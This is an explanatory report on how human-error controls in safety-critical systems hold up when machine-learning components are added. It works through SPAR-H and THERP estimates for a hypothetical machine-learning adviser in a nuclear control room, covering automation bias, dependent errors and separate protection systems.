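# Human-error controls in safety-critical systems with machine-learning components

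## What human-error controls assume, and what machine learning changes

A safety-critical system is an engineered system whose failure or malfunction can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, reactor shutdown systems, train brakes and radiotherapy machines. The people who design, run and repair these systems make errors, so the organisations in charge add human-error controls, which are arrangements that prevent errors, catch them or limit their effects. Most of these controls split a job between people who check one another, reserve it for people with the right training, or set out its steps in writing.

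Engineers and managers developed these controls for pumps, valves, relays and, later, conventional software. Many safety-critical systems now also contain a machine-learning component, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. To fit an image recogniser, an algorithm runs it on a large set of labelled photographs, adds up its errors in a score called the loss, and adjusts its numerical settings, often millions or billions of them, to reduce the loss. According to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by an expert committee of the US National Academies, machine learning now matches or exceeds human performance in many tasks. But such a component can give a wrong answer with no alarm while every part of it works as built, and in circumstances that nobody thought to list.

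### Types of human error

The usual vocabulary for human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason. *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a small accident that illustrates most of it. An operator was filling a tank, a job he knew well and expected to take about thirty minutes. Someone had fitted a wider pipe, so the tank filled much faster than before. When the high-level alarms sounded, he ignored them because he thought the tank could not be full so soon, and it overflowed.

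Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, separates failures of execution from failures of planning. Slips and lapses are failures of execution, in which the plan is right but the action goes wrong. It would have been a slip if the operator had meant to open the valve to this tank and opened the one beside it, and a lapse if the telephone had rung and he had forgotten that the pump was running. Both happen in familiar work that needs little thought, and experienced people still make them. A mistake is a failure of planning, in which someone does the wrong thing believing it to be right. The overflow was a rule-based mistake because the operator applied a rule that had always worked for him after the fact it depended on had changed. If the plant had sent him an unfamiliar liquid that foamed, he would have had to reason from first principles, and a wrong conclusion would have been a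 knowledge-based mistake.

Unlike slips, lapses and mistakes, violations are deliberate. Suppose the alarm had gone off falsely every week for a year, and the shift had started silencing it without looking. They would be breaking the procedure on purpose, though not out of malice. HSE lists frequent false alarms among the design features that encourage people to break rules. The types matter because their remedies differ. HSE advises that training does not eliminate slips and lapses, but better design makes them rarer and easier to survive. Training does help against mistakes. To address violations, managers first need to find out why people break the rule.

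Reason also distinguishes active errors from latent conditions by when they take effect. An active error is an unsafe act at the point of work with an immediate effect, such as the operator's dismissal of the alarm. Managers, designers or maintenance staff create latent conditions, which can lie unnoticed for years. In this case they were the wider pipe and the fact that nobody had told the operator about it. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) used the earlier term "latent failures", but "conditions" fits better because the decision behind one need not be wrong. Widening the pipe may have been perfectly sensible. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) combines active errors and latent conditions in the "Swiss cheese" model. A hazardous plant has several layers of defence, each with holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when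 holes in many layers line up for a moment.

Reason's 1990 evidence for looking beyond operators for the causes of accidents came from nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had traced 180 significant events to 387 root causes, and it attributed 52 percent of these causes to human performance and 33 percent to deficient design. Reason estimated that operators had initiated only about 8 percent of the total. Failures to follow procedures made up 16 percent of the human performance problems, which is also about 8 percent of the total, so his estimate appears to leave out operators who erred because of poor training or instructions. Including them would give a higher number. Still, deficient procedures and documentation made up 43 percent of the human performance problems, far more than failures to follow procedures.

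### Three families of control and their rank

Separation of responsibilities gives an action and its check to different people or teams, so that one error does not get past both. Under a two-person rule, neither person may complete the action alone. Independent checking is looser. At the tank, one operator would set the valves, and a colleague would walk the line afterwards and check each valve against a list. DOE (1993), a US Department of Energy standard, defines independent verification as a check by a separate qualified person that an operation, or the position of a component, conforms to established criteria. Sometimes a check afterwards comes too late, for instance when a wrongly placed electrical jumper could shut down critical equipment. In those cases, the two people identify the component separately and agree on the action, and the second watches the first carry it out. In *Human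 factors*, Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, recommends independent checking against slips and lapses in particular.

Qualification restricts a job to people who have shown that they can do it. Written procedures let people work out what to do in advance, at a calmer time. HSE suggests them for rare events, so that staff do not have to make a complex diagnosis or calculation on the spot. Plants combine the three families of control. For example, the Department of Energy's verifier is a qualified second person who checks the valve against written criteria.

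Safety professionals rank all of this fairly low. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, give five kinds of measure in order of preference, which translate to the tank as follows:

- Elimination: the plant stops storing the flammable liquid.
- Substitution: it stores a less dangerous liquid.
- Engineering controls: a float switch closes the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full.
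- Administrative controls: staff follow a filling procedure, train for it and check one another.
- Personal protective equipment: people near the tank wear protective clothing.

CDC prefers elimination, substitution and engineering controls because they work without significant human interaction. Administrative controls and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and supervisors. The agency wrote its list for workers' exposure to hazards. The list includes training but not independent checks, which also need continuing effort and so belong with the administrative controls.

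Machine learning makes the ranking less clear. Suppose the plant replaces the float switch with a learned model that estimates the level from camera images and pump data and closes the valve itself. The tank still nominally has an engineering control. But if the model is sometimes wrong, the plant needs someone to watch it, a procedure for overriding it, and training in when to do so. The engineering control then depends on administrative controls, which matter more than they did with the float switch.

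### Five assumptions

Whether they can carry it depends on five things that the controls take for granted:

1. People can list the failures beforehand.
2. People can notice a failure when it happens.
3. Staff understand how the equipment fails.
4. The checker's errors are unrelated to those of the person or machine under check.
5. The equipment stays as its owner or regulator approved it.

Nobody can write a procedure for an event that nobody has thought of, and a second check adds little if the second person errs whenever the first one does. Most of the conditions that these controls depend on were met in the tank accident. Anyone listing possible failures would have included an overflow, and the alarm sounded. The operator failed because he did not know about a change to the equipment.

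Safety engineering begins with a list of possible failures. The National Academies committee describes its core as identifying every harm that a system could cause, then estimating how severe and how probable each one is. Human reliability analysis, which estimates how likely staff are to fail at a task, also requires analysts to know which tasks and failures to consider. Both are feasible in a closed world, an environment that engineers have fully mapped and modelled. Machine learning attracts designers largely because it lets systems work in open worlds, such as public roads. The committee finds that new kinds of vehicle, object or disease will appear in open worlds even within a system's operational domain, meaning the conditions for which engineers designed it and in which its owner may use it.

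Adding a novelty detector is an obvious safeguard, but the committee found that such detectors are never perfect. A novelty detector compares each input with the kinds of thing the component met in training and raises an alarm when it matches none. However, a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its training classes apart. If a new object differs in some other respect, the network represents it much like a familiar one, and the detector has no difference to detect. A level model whose training images showed only still liquids, for example, might have no internal feature for foam. Engineers can hold back some unusual examples and count how many the detector catches, but the count predicts future performance only if future unfamiliar inputs resemble the held-back ones, which no one can test before the system goes into service.

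Failures become harder to notice because a learned component can err without a fault. An inspector can find the stuck part in a float switch, but a learned component produces some wrong outputs in normal operation, because training seldom brings the loss to zero, and even zero loss on the training examples does not guarantee correct outputs on new ones. A wrong output or a loss of accuracy that triggers no alarm is called a silent failure. The committee compares the 97.0 percent accuracy that a 2019 paper reported on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that it gives as a common baseline for a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component. The error rate in the paper is thirty million times that baseline.

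The comparison is loose, because one number is based on photographs and the committee's summary gives no unit, such as hours or uses, for the other. People who read images for a living do not come near one error in a billion either, so human accuracy is the fairer yardstick where a component takes over a human task. Still, the gap shows that designers cannot rely on the component alone. The committee suggests adding another kind of sensor, such as radar, which can work where a camera fails, or having the component estimate its uncertainty in each case. If those estimates are well calibrated, 99 percent of the outputs given 99 percent confidence are correct, and a vehicle can slow down when confidence drops. However, engineers have to calibrate on data that they expect to resemble conditions in service, and the confidence estimates become unreliable when actual conditions differ from those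 data.

Training teaches staff how equipment fails. An operator learns, for example, that floats stick and that cold weather thickens the liquid. Learned components, however, can rely on accidental correlations that nobody would guess from the machine's purpose. The committee describes a system for distinguishing bears from dogs that used snow in the background as critical evidence for a bear. Such a system may score well as long as the test photographs contain the same correlation. Inspecting the system helps little, because no one can yet identify coverage gaps or errors from the internals of a large network, and there is no written specification to compare it with, only the training examples. Engineers can alter the backgrounds and see whether the answer changes, or use tools that mark which regions of an image drove the answer, but the committee says both approaches need further development.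 Trainers can therefore teach staff only about the shortcuts that engineers have found.

Independence is a matter of simple arithmetic. Let A be the event that the first person misses a wrongly set valve and B the event that the checker misses it too. The chance that both miss it is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If a person and a checker each miss one error in a hundred, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss one in ten thousand. If the checker has heard that everything was fine, and therefore misses half of what the first person missed, both will miss one in two hundred. This increase in the chance of a second failure after a first is called dependence, and it also occurs between people and machines. An operator who reads "60 percent full" on the model's display before looking at the gauge may never form his own judgement. Following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act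 because the machine gave no prompt, is called automation bias. Replacing the operator with a second model may not help, because two models that share training data can have the same gap, so the committee wants verification staff to collect their own data.

Machine learning strains the assumption that equipment stays as it was approved. First, the surroundings can change while the component does not. A learned model usually achieves a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases, so its errors multiply if those cases become common. The committee's example is a medical imaging system that engineers train on data from a university hospital and then install in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Second, engineers change the component on purpose. For open worlds, the committee requires a continuous loop in which staff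 detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain the system. Each retraining produces a component that nobody has approved yet. It can also make what operators have learned about the system wrong. A worker may have found out over months that the level model reads low at dusk. If an update changes that, the worker is in the same position as the man with the thirty-minute rule.

### The work that automation leaves to people

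If the component cannot be perfect, a natural response is to keep a person beside it who can step in. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants and flight decks, is the classic argument against relying on this. Bainbridge observed that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. The operator's remaining duties are to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

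Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Someone who has only watched for years may have become inexperienced again, yet usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the task requires more skill than average. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over at once has no time to learn its current state.

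Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Alarms therefore have to detect abnormal conditions, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators must also judge whether the computer is doing its job well, even though it was installed because it does that job better than they do.

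Automation complacency is the reduced monitoring of a machine that usually works. A complacent operator checks the level model's output too rarely or not at all, whereas automation bias can lead an operator to believe a wrong output even after looking at it carefully. High reliability encourages both, which makes a component that errs one time in a thousand difficult to supervise.

Bainbridge proposed remedies, including a period of hands-on control in every shift and practice on simulators. Because no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, she concluded that training should teach general strategies more than specific responses. The most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the largest investment in training. She argued from studies of process control and aviation, with few measurements of her own, and did not discuss learned components. But a large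 share of the failures that such components add are ones nobody has listed, and she thought those were the hardest to arrange practice for.

### Strains that came before machine learning

The five assumptions did not always hold even with conventional equipment. In 1994 an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and injured 26 people, none seriously. Flammable liquid had kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet was closed. According to HSE, the causes included a control system that gave a wrong reading of a valve's state, modifications that no one had fully assessed, and displays that gave operators no overview of the process. Staff could not readily see the failure or follow what the equipment was doing.

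Reason had remarked four years earlier that layers of computerised defence make a plant opaque to the people who run it, and that no one can foresee all the local events that might set off an accident. Bainbridge had pointed out that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, and she argued that automatic systems should fail obviously. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that training, procedures and design can also enlarge the problems they were meant to solve. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers failures that occur without a fault, when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its abilities.

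Machine learning makes an old difficulty worse for several of these assumptions. It most clearly undermines the assumption that people can find problems in advance. With enough work, an engineer can check conventional software line by line against its written specification. Reason's case for looking for latent conditions also depended on people being able to find and repair them before an accident, which he thought was much harder for the particular forms of active error. A gap in a training set is a latent condition in his sense, because someone chose the data long before the component failed. But the National Academies committee finds that novelty detectors, and detectors meant to recognise when a system has left its operational domain, are valid only if certain assumptions about the training data hold, and no one can check those assumptions before deployment. Part of the search therefore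 has to continue while the system is in use, and the staff who operate it have to do much of that work.

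## Estimating human error in a nuclear control room with a machine-learning adviser

Nuclear engineers have estimated operators' error rates for more than forty years, and their formulas are public, so anyone can calculate how a machine-learning adviser changes the estimate. Suppose a plant's steam generators, which use the reactor's heat to make steam, begin to receive less water. Alarms sound, and the crew has to decide whether a pump has failed, a valve has closed or a level sensor is giving a false reading. A model trained on records of earlier disturbances uses the same instrument readings to identify the most likely cause and display it. The crew can follow this advice or override it.

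The scenario is hypothetical, but Andreas Bye's *AI and Operational Boundaries* (2026) discusses similar ideas, such as software that filters floods of alarms and large language models that help operators diagnose the plant's state. Bye manages the Halden project, a Norway-based research programme on people and technology in nuclear plants, under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency.

### How a crew's error enters the plant's risk

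A probabilistic risk assessment sets out what can go wrong at a plant, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Analysts draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a disturbance and forks wherever a pump, an automatic system or a crew may succeed or fail. They estimate a probability for each fork and multiply along a path to find how often the plant would reach its end. Where a fork depends on people, analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate the probability that they fail, called the human error probability.

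In this example, the water supply falls once in ten years, the crew misdiagnoses the cause 4 times in 100, and the automatic emergency pumps fail once in 1,000 demands. If these failures are unrelated, the plant loses its cooling water 0.1 × 0.04 × 0.001 = 0.000004 times a year, or once in 250,000 years. The figures for the water supply and the pumps are invented, but the 4 in 100 comes from the estimate below. If the crew misdiagnosed the cause ten times as often, the plant would lose its cooling water ten times as often.

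The oldest method still in common use is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain wrote the first reports on it in the early 1960s. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* came out as a draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983. An analyst using THERP breaks a job into small tasks, draws them as a tree, gives each task an error probability and combines the results. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explains how to do this as part of a plant's risk assessment. Analysts still use THERP's numbers. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that analysts have applied these numbers in many other industries and to technology newer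 than anything in a 1983 control room.

SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2005, is quicker to apply. The analyst starts from a nominal error probability, 0.01 for a diagnosis or 0.001 for an action, and multiplies it by performance shaping factors for conditions such as stress, complexity, training and interface quality. Most of the multipliers derive from THERP.

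The NRC's newer method is IDHEAS, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022) describe the version for assessing events and plant conditions in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. The NRC has explored replacing SPAR-H with IDHEAS-ECA. An analyst using IDHEAS identifies the mental step in which the crew could fail, then the conditions that make that failure more likely. The method is still under examination, and the NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for the form of its calculation.

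### Working SPAR-H through

The crew has to make a diagnosis, so the analyst starts from 0.01. Stress is high, which doubles the figure, and the disturbance is moderately complex, which doubles it again:

0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04.

The estimate of 0.04 is for a crew without the adviser. SPAR-H has no factor for an adviser, so the analyst has to express its effect through an existing factor. The natural candidate is the factor for ergonomics and the human-machine interface, which also covers the adequacy of software. Rating the interface as nominal leaves the estimate unchanged, rating it as poor multiplies the estimate by 10, and rating it as misleading multiplies it by 50.

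Plain multiplication now breaks down. With a misleading interface, the product of the factors is 2 × 2 × 50 = 200, and 0.01 × 200 = 2, which cannot be a probability. When three or more factors are adverse, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction formula:

p·F / (p·(F − 1) + 1),

where p is the nominal error probability and F is the product of the factors. For a poor interface F is 40, and the result is 0.4 / 1.39, or about 0.29. For a misleading one it is 2 / 2.99, or about 0.67. The formula amounts to multiplying the odds of an error by F instead of the probability. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and 200 times that is 200 to 99, which is again 0.67.

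Changing only the analyst's rating of the display raises the estimate from 4 percent to 67 percent, a factor of about 17. An analyst could defend any of the three ratings. The display may be clear and well placed, which supports "nominal", but it may also give no reasons for its diagnosis, which supports "poor". Whenever the advice is wrong, the display is also "misleading" in the ordinary sense of the word. A SPAR-H rating describes a condition that lasts for the whole task, such as a badly labelled panel. But the adviser works well in most disturbances and badly in a few, and the crew does not know which kind it is facing.

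An analyst could also count the adviser under factors other than the interface. Skogstad and colleagues suggest complexity, or training if the operators do not know the system well. Petro-HRA, a related method for the oil industry, has a teamwork factor that might apply if people came to regard the adviser as a colleague. Two careful analysts could therefore rate the same adviser under different factors and get different answers, and an analyst who used two factors might count the same effect twice.

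### When the crew checks the adviser

An analyst can avoid the interface rating by treating the adviser and the crew as two successive checks, both of which must fail for a wrong diagnosis to get through. Suppose the adviser is wrong 5 percent of the time and a checker working alone would miss 1 percent of such errors. If the two failures are independent, both occur with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or once in 2,000 disturbances.

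They are unlikely to be unrelated, and THERP has formulas for this dependence. With p now standing for the chance that the second person fails when working independently, the chance after a first failure is

- (1 + 19p) / 20 at low dependence,
- (1 + 6p) / 7 at moderate dependence,
- (1 + p) / 2 at high dependence.

At zero dependence it is simply p, and at complete dependence it is 1. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five are cases of one expression, a + (1 − a)p. The weight a is the share of cases in which the second failure simply follows from the first, and THERP sets it at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. In the remaining cases, the second person does as well as if nothing had happened. For the adviser and its checker, the formulas give:

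| Dependence | Checker misses wrong advice | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Low | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 0.0076 |
| High | 0.505 | 0.025 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.05 |

Even low dependence makes a joint failure six times as likely, and it sharply limits the benefit of a more accurate checker. If training cut the checker's error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, joint failures would be a tenth as frequent if the checks were independent. At low dependence, the probability of joint failure would fall only from about 0.0030 to 0.0025, because most of it comes from the 5 percent of cases in which the checker's skill makes no difference. Money would probably do more good if spent on making the checker look at the instruments before the advice than on making the checker more accurate.

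Swain and Guttmann developed THERP's dependence formulas for human tasks, and applying them to a machine is an assumption. The analyst chooses a level of dependence by judging how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time. That makes sense when one tired crew performs two steps of a procedure. But an adviser's error reaches the crew as a statement on a screen, and its effect depends on how plausible the statement looks. An absurd diagnosis might even make the crew more careful. The formulas cannot represent this, because the dependence term *a* cannot fall below zero.

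The weights are uncertain for people as well. Yang and Park report that THERP's values have no documented technical basis, and that the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. As a first step towards revising them, Yang and Park used records of student operators raising a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 percent power. For pairs of actions, they calculated how often a participant who failed one also failed the next. Their eight examples give values of *a* from about 20 percent to 100 percent, all above THERP's moderate level. With *a* at 20 percent, the adviser and the checker would fail together about once in 100 disturbances.

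The analysis gives reason to distrust the old weights, but it rests on too few errors to supply better ones yet. Each pair has between 12 and 16 trials, with one or two double failures. One of the 100 percent values comes from a single student who failed both steps. The list includes only pairs with at least one double failure. Any pairs without one would have had a value of zero, so the true average could be much lower. The researchers call their analysis preliminary, and they used students because professional operators rarely made errors on the simplified simulator.

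A fixed weight also doesn't show where dependence comes from. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) separates two mechanisms. In one, two actions share a cause, such as the same procedure or the same source of readings, so a failure in the first is evidence of a problem with what both rely on. In the other, the first failure changes conditions for the second action by adding stress or using up time. In the NRC's dependence model for IDHEAS, the analyst similarly identifies how the first failure changes the context of later actions.

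The adviser and the crew share the plant's instruments, so a faulty reading can mislead both even if the crew never looks at the advice. Suppose that one disturbance in 100 comes with a faulty reading, and that the adviser is then wrong 80 percent of the time and the crew 50 percent. Suppose also that their overall error rates remain 5 percent and 1 percent. When the adviser is wrong, the chance that a reading is faulty rises from 1 percent to 16 percent, and the chance that the crew is wrong rises from 1 percent to about 8 percent. Both are wrong in about 0.42 percent of disturbances, about eight times as often as if their errors were independent, even without automation bias. A second sensor of another type would help here, but showing the crew the instruments before the advice would not.

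Some work on AI safety starts by assuming that human and AI errors are independent. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI can still make a laboratory safer by catching hazards that a researcher misses. If the researcher spots 80 percent of hazards and the AI spots 70 percent, he multiplies the two miss rates, 0.2 × 0.3, and finds that only 6 percent of hazards escape both. He recognises that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but he expects an advisory AI's errors to be largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. With THERP's high dependence, 18 percent of hazards would escape, only slightly fewer than the 20 percent that the researcher misses alone. Radpour is right that an AI does not get tired, but his table assumes that the researcher looks just as hard when an AI is also checking, which needs to be measured. It also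 assumes that people act on every correct warning.

### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

A fuller model has to include the harm a crew does by rejecting good advice. The adviser may be right or wrong, and the crew may follow or override it, which makes four branches. Suppose the adviser is right 95 percent of the time, and the crew overrides 2 percent of the right advice and follows half of the wrong advice.

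| Adviser | Crew | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows | 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 | Correct diagnosis |
| Right | Overrides | 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 | Wrong diagnosis |
| Wrong | Follows | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | Wrong diagnosis |
| Wrong | Overrides | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 | Correct diagnosis |

The crew fails in 0.019 + 0.025 = 0.044 of cases, or 4.4 percent, compared with the SPAR-H estimate of 4 percent without the adviser. The crew therefore does slightly worse with an adviser that is right 19 times out of 20. The 4.4 percent figure is also slightly low, because the table assumes that a crew that rejects a wrong diagnosis always finds the right one. If such a crew erred at its unaided rate of 4 percent, the total would be 4.5 percent.

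Neither the 50 percent nor the 2 percent comes from a control room, so the calculation shows only that a 95 percent accurate adviser need not help. It does show what whether it helps depends on. In general the crew fails with probability

(1 − A)·f + A·r,

where A is the adviser's accuracy, f the share of wrong advice that the crew follows and r the share of right advice that it overrides. With the other numbers held fixed, the adviser breaks even when its accuracy reaches about 96 percent, or when the crew follows no more than 42 percent of the wrong advice. If the crew followed only 20 percent, it would fail 2.9 percent of the time, which is a real improvement. The same software can therefore make one crew safer than it was and another less safe.

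Average accuracy can also overstate the adviser's reliability, because learned models tend to do worse on rare cases and risk assessments concentrate on rare disturbances. If accuracy fell to 70 percent in an unusual accident and the crew, unaware of this, treated the advice as before, they would fail 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 16.4 percent of the time. An analyst therefore needs to estimate A from tests on the accident in question, not from the model's overall score. Crews also do worse in unfamiliar accidents, so f is likely to rise in the same accidents where A falls.

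### Whether the existing methods still serve

Skogstad and colleagues see three obstacles to using the existing methods. First, AI is hard to fit into the calculation because the methods use fixed categories for tasks and conditions, large models are opaque, and a system that keeps learning soon makes the analysis out of date. Second, AI changes the operator's job. People who come to rely on a good system may gradually stop taking part in decisions without anyone having planned it, while formally remaining in charge. Third, AI indirectly affects training, staffing, professional status and workplace culture. As an example of lost status, they cite the airline pilot Chesley Sullenberger, who wrote that pilots had once ranked one step below astronauts and now ranked one step above bus drivers.

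They base their case on interviews and their own experience with risk analysis. They concede that analysts could put AI under the existing factors, since most methods already have one that covers software, but nobody set the values of those factors with AI in mind. They would prefer new task types and new factors, or a move to dynamic methods, which simulate the operator's work as it unfolds.

Bye comes to nearly the opposite conclusion, though he does not discuss their paper. He accepts that new digital equipment can create new ways for crews to fail, but he doubts that building it with AI adds more. In his view, human reliability analysis depends on the person's role in relation to the technology. Most modern methods start from that role, so analysts can keep using them. An operator who has to decide whether to believe a display is in much the same position when an algorithm fitted its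 rules to data as when a programmer wrote them.

The four-branch model supports Bye on the structure of the analysis, because it describes the crew's part completely, as following or overriding, without depending on how the adviser works inside. Jafarli and Al-Douri give a practical example in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*. They analysed the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 using Phoenix, a method that sorts crew failures into gathering information, deciding and acting. One faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought it. They found 13 failures of seven kinds and traced them to conditions such as poor training, noise and stress. But the software followed written rules, and they knew from the accident reports what it had done. Skogstad and colleagues expect such retrospective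 analysis to be much easier than prediction because the system's behaviour is already known. Jafarli and Al-Douri conclude that someone still has to define the failure modes of AI systems and estimate their probabilities.

The calculations favour Skogstad and colleagues. SPAR-H can be applied to the adviser, but it gives error probabilities from 0.04 to 0.67, depending on how the analyst rates the interface. An analyst could instead rate the interface separately for each branch, as nominal when the advice is right and misleading when it is wrong. That gives 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.67, or about 7 percent. Wrong advice alone accounts for 3.3 points of this, so the adviser would lower the crew's error rate only if right advice cut it from 4 percent to below 0.7 percent. This is a more sensible use of the method than a single rating, but it still depends on the multiplier of 50, which was not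 derived from crews who know that their adviser is sometimes wrong.

Their worry about systems that keep changing applies only to some advisers. Bye observes that engineers can, to some extent, check that a machine-learning algorithm gives the same output for the same input, and so treat it much like ordinary software. A plant could freeze the model and repeat the analysis at each update, but the crew's behavior can still change. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 95 to 97 percent, and the crew, after a year of good advice, now follows 80 percent of the wrong advice instead of half. The crew then fails 0.03 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.02 = 4.3 percent of the time, almost the same as before, because its growing reliance has offset nearly all of the improvement. A risk assessment that changed only the accuracy would have shown a drop to 3.4 percent.

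Bye also shares Bainbridge's concern about operators who only monitor, and asks whether a generation that has only ever reviewed a machine's work will be able to review it well. He suggests what he calls a wild idea, which is to have a language model give good and bad advice in random order so that operators stay alert. The branches show that this would be demanding in a working plant. If half the advice were wrong, the crew could follow no more than 6 percent of it before doing worse than it does alone. The idea is much more attractive on a simulator, where a wrong diagnosis hurts nobody.

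The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Bye shows that analysts can keep the framework, and Skogstad and colleagues show that it lacks values for this kind of equipment. The missing values matter more for a risk assessment, because even a well-organised analysis can't produce a sound result from an invented number.

### A separate protection system

If nobody can estimate the adviser's effect well, a plant can try to rely less on the estimate. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe Use of AI*, distinguish a safe AI from one that people use safely. They argue that the AI itself need not be safe, even when it controls a hazardous system.

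Bye's argument for nuclear plants starts from a learned controller that regulated the level of a tank in the chemical industry when a conventional controller could not. Engineers can limit what such a controller reads and what it may change, which lets them test it for its intended use. If it fails, a separate system deals with the consequences. In a nuclear plant, this is the protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Its designers rely on diverse equipment, analogue backups and formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how software behaves. The safety claim that the owner makes to the regulator can then rest on this conventional system rather than on the AI.

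He has a strong reason for wanting a separate system. AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94 percent of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. No plausible improvement in an adviser would close that gap soon, but a separate system can limit the risk without it. In the event tree above, the emergency pumps failed once in a thousand demands. With a crew error probability of 0.04, the plant would lose its cooling water 4 times in a million years. At 0.67, it would do so 67 times. Even if the crew were wrong every time, it would do so only 100 times, so the pumps limit the risk however the analyst rates the adviser.

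The upper limit holds only if a misled crew cannot override the pumps. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators cut it back because they had misread the state of the reactor. An adviser that wrongly attributes a low water level to a faulty sensor could lead a crew to do the same. The protection system also needs its own instruments. Otherwise, one bad reading could both cause the adviser to give bad advice and keep the pumps from starting.

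A controller is also easier to confine than an adviser. Engineers can limit how far and how fast a controller moves a valve, but an operator who believes an adviser can act on its advice with any switch in the room. Bye leaves open when a system counts as confined and whether there are hidden links between systems. One possible link is maintenance, which can leave latent conditions behind. Engineers also now use language models to search old event reports, and a plant would create another link if it connected one of these models to a tool that advises the control room.

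A further limit is that many of the human actions counted in risk assessments come after automatic equipment has failed or lost power. In an example analysed by Cheng and colleagues, a plant has lost all alternating current, and about ten minutes later three operators go out to open the steam relief valves by hand, with some 128 turns of the mechanism. If an adviser sent them to the wrong valve, no conventional system would be left to compensate for the error. The safety claim can rest on a separate protection system early in an accident, but during recovery the crew's error probability counts in full, including the adviser's influence on it.

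### Recent work and the missing data

The NRC and the Halden project have both addressed the subject publicly in the past two years, mainly with principles and questions. The programme for *Me, Myself, and AI*, a session at the NRC's Regulatory Information Conference in March 2026, lists an NRC human factors psychologist, a director at Idaho National Laboratory, the chief engineer of a Westinghouse microreactor and Bye. According to its opening line, AI and autonomous technologies are redefining "operational boundaries". In a paper he presented in July 2026, Bye rejects that idea and wants the industry to define the boundaries first, then set requirements for each area according to its risk. His main conclusion is that AI should not be used in safety systems or plant control without human oversight and control, and that designers should fix the operators' role at the start and test it in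 simulated conditions. Winther and Fredriksen wrote their 2025 paper at Bye's institute. None of this work supplies an error rate for a crew with a machine-learning adviser.

Good data are scarce even without AI. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, count the shortage of high-quality data and the reliance on expert judgement among the field's persistent limitations. For the control room in this example, an analyst would need:

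- the adviser's accuracy in each kind of accident, including rare ones;
- the share of wrong advice that trained crews follow, and the share of right advice that they override;
- how often the adviser and the crew are wrong together because they rely on the same readings;
- how these numbers change after months of use and after each update.

Researchers have measured how doctors respond to wrong advice in breast screening, but reading an X-ray differs too much from handling a plant emergency to apply those percentages to a control-room crew.

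Simulator studies could supply some of the numbers, though they would have to be large. The simulator programme from which Yang and Park took their data includes 36 professional operators. If each of 36 professionals received one piece of wrong advice and 18 followed it, the estimated probability of following wrong advice would be 50 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 34 to 66 percent. Over that range, the crew in the four-branch model fails between 3.6 and 5.2 percent of the time, so the study could not show whether the adviser was better or worse than no adviser. Operators also work in crews, which would leave fewer than 36 independent results. Repeating the test on the same people would add data but bias the estimate, because operators who had caught several of the adviser's errors in one afternoon would trust it less than operators who had used it for a year without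 seeing it fail.

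## Experiments on noticing that an automated aid has become less accurate

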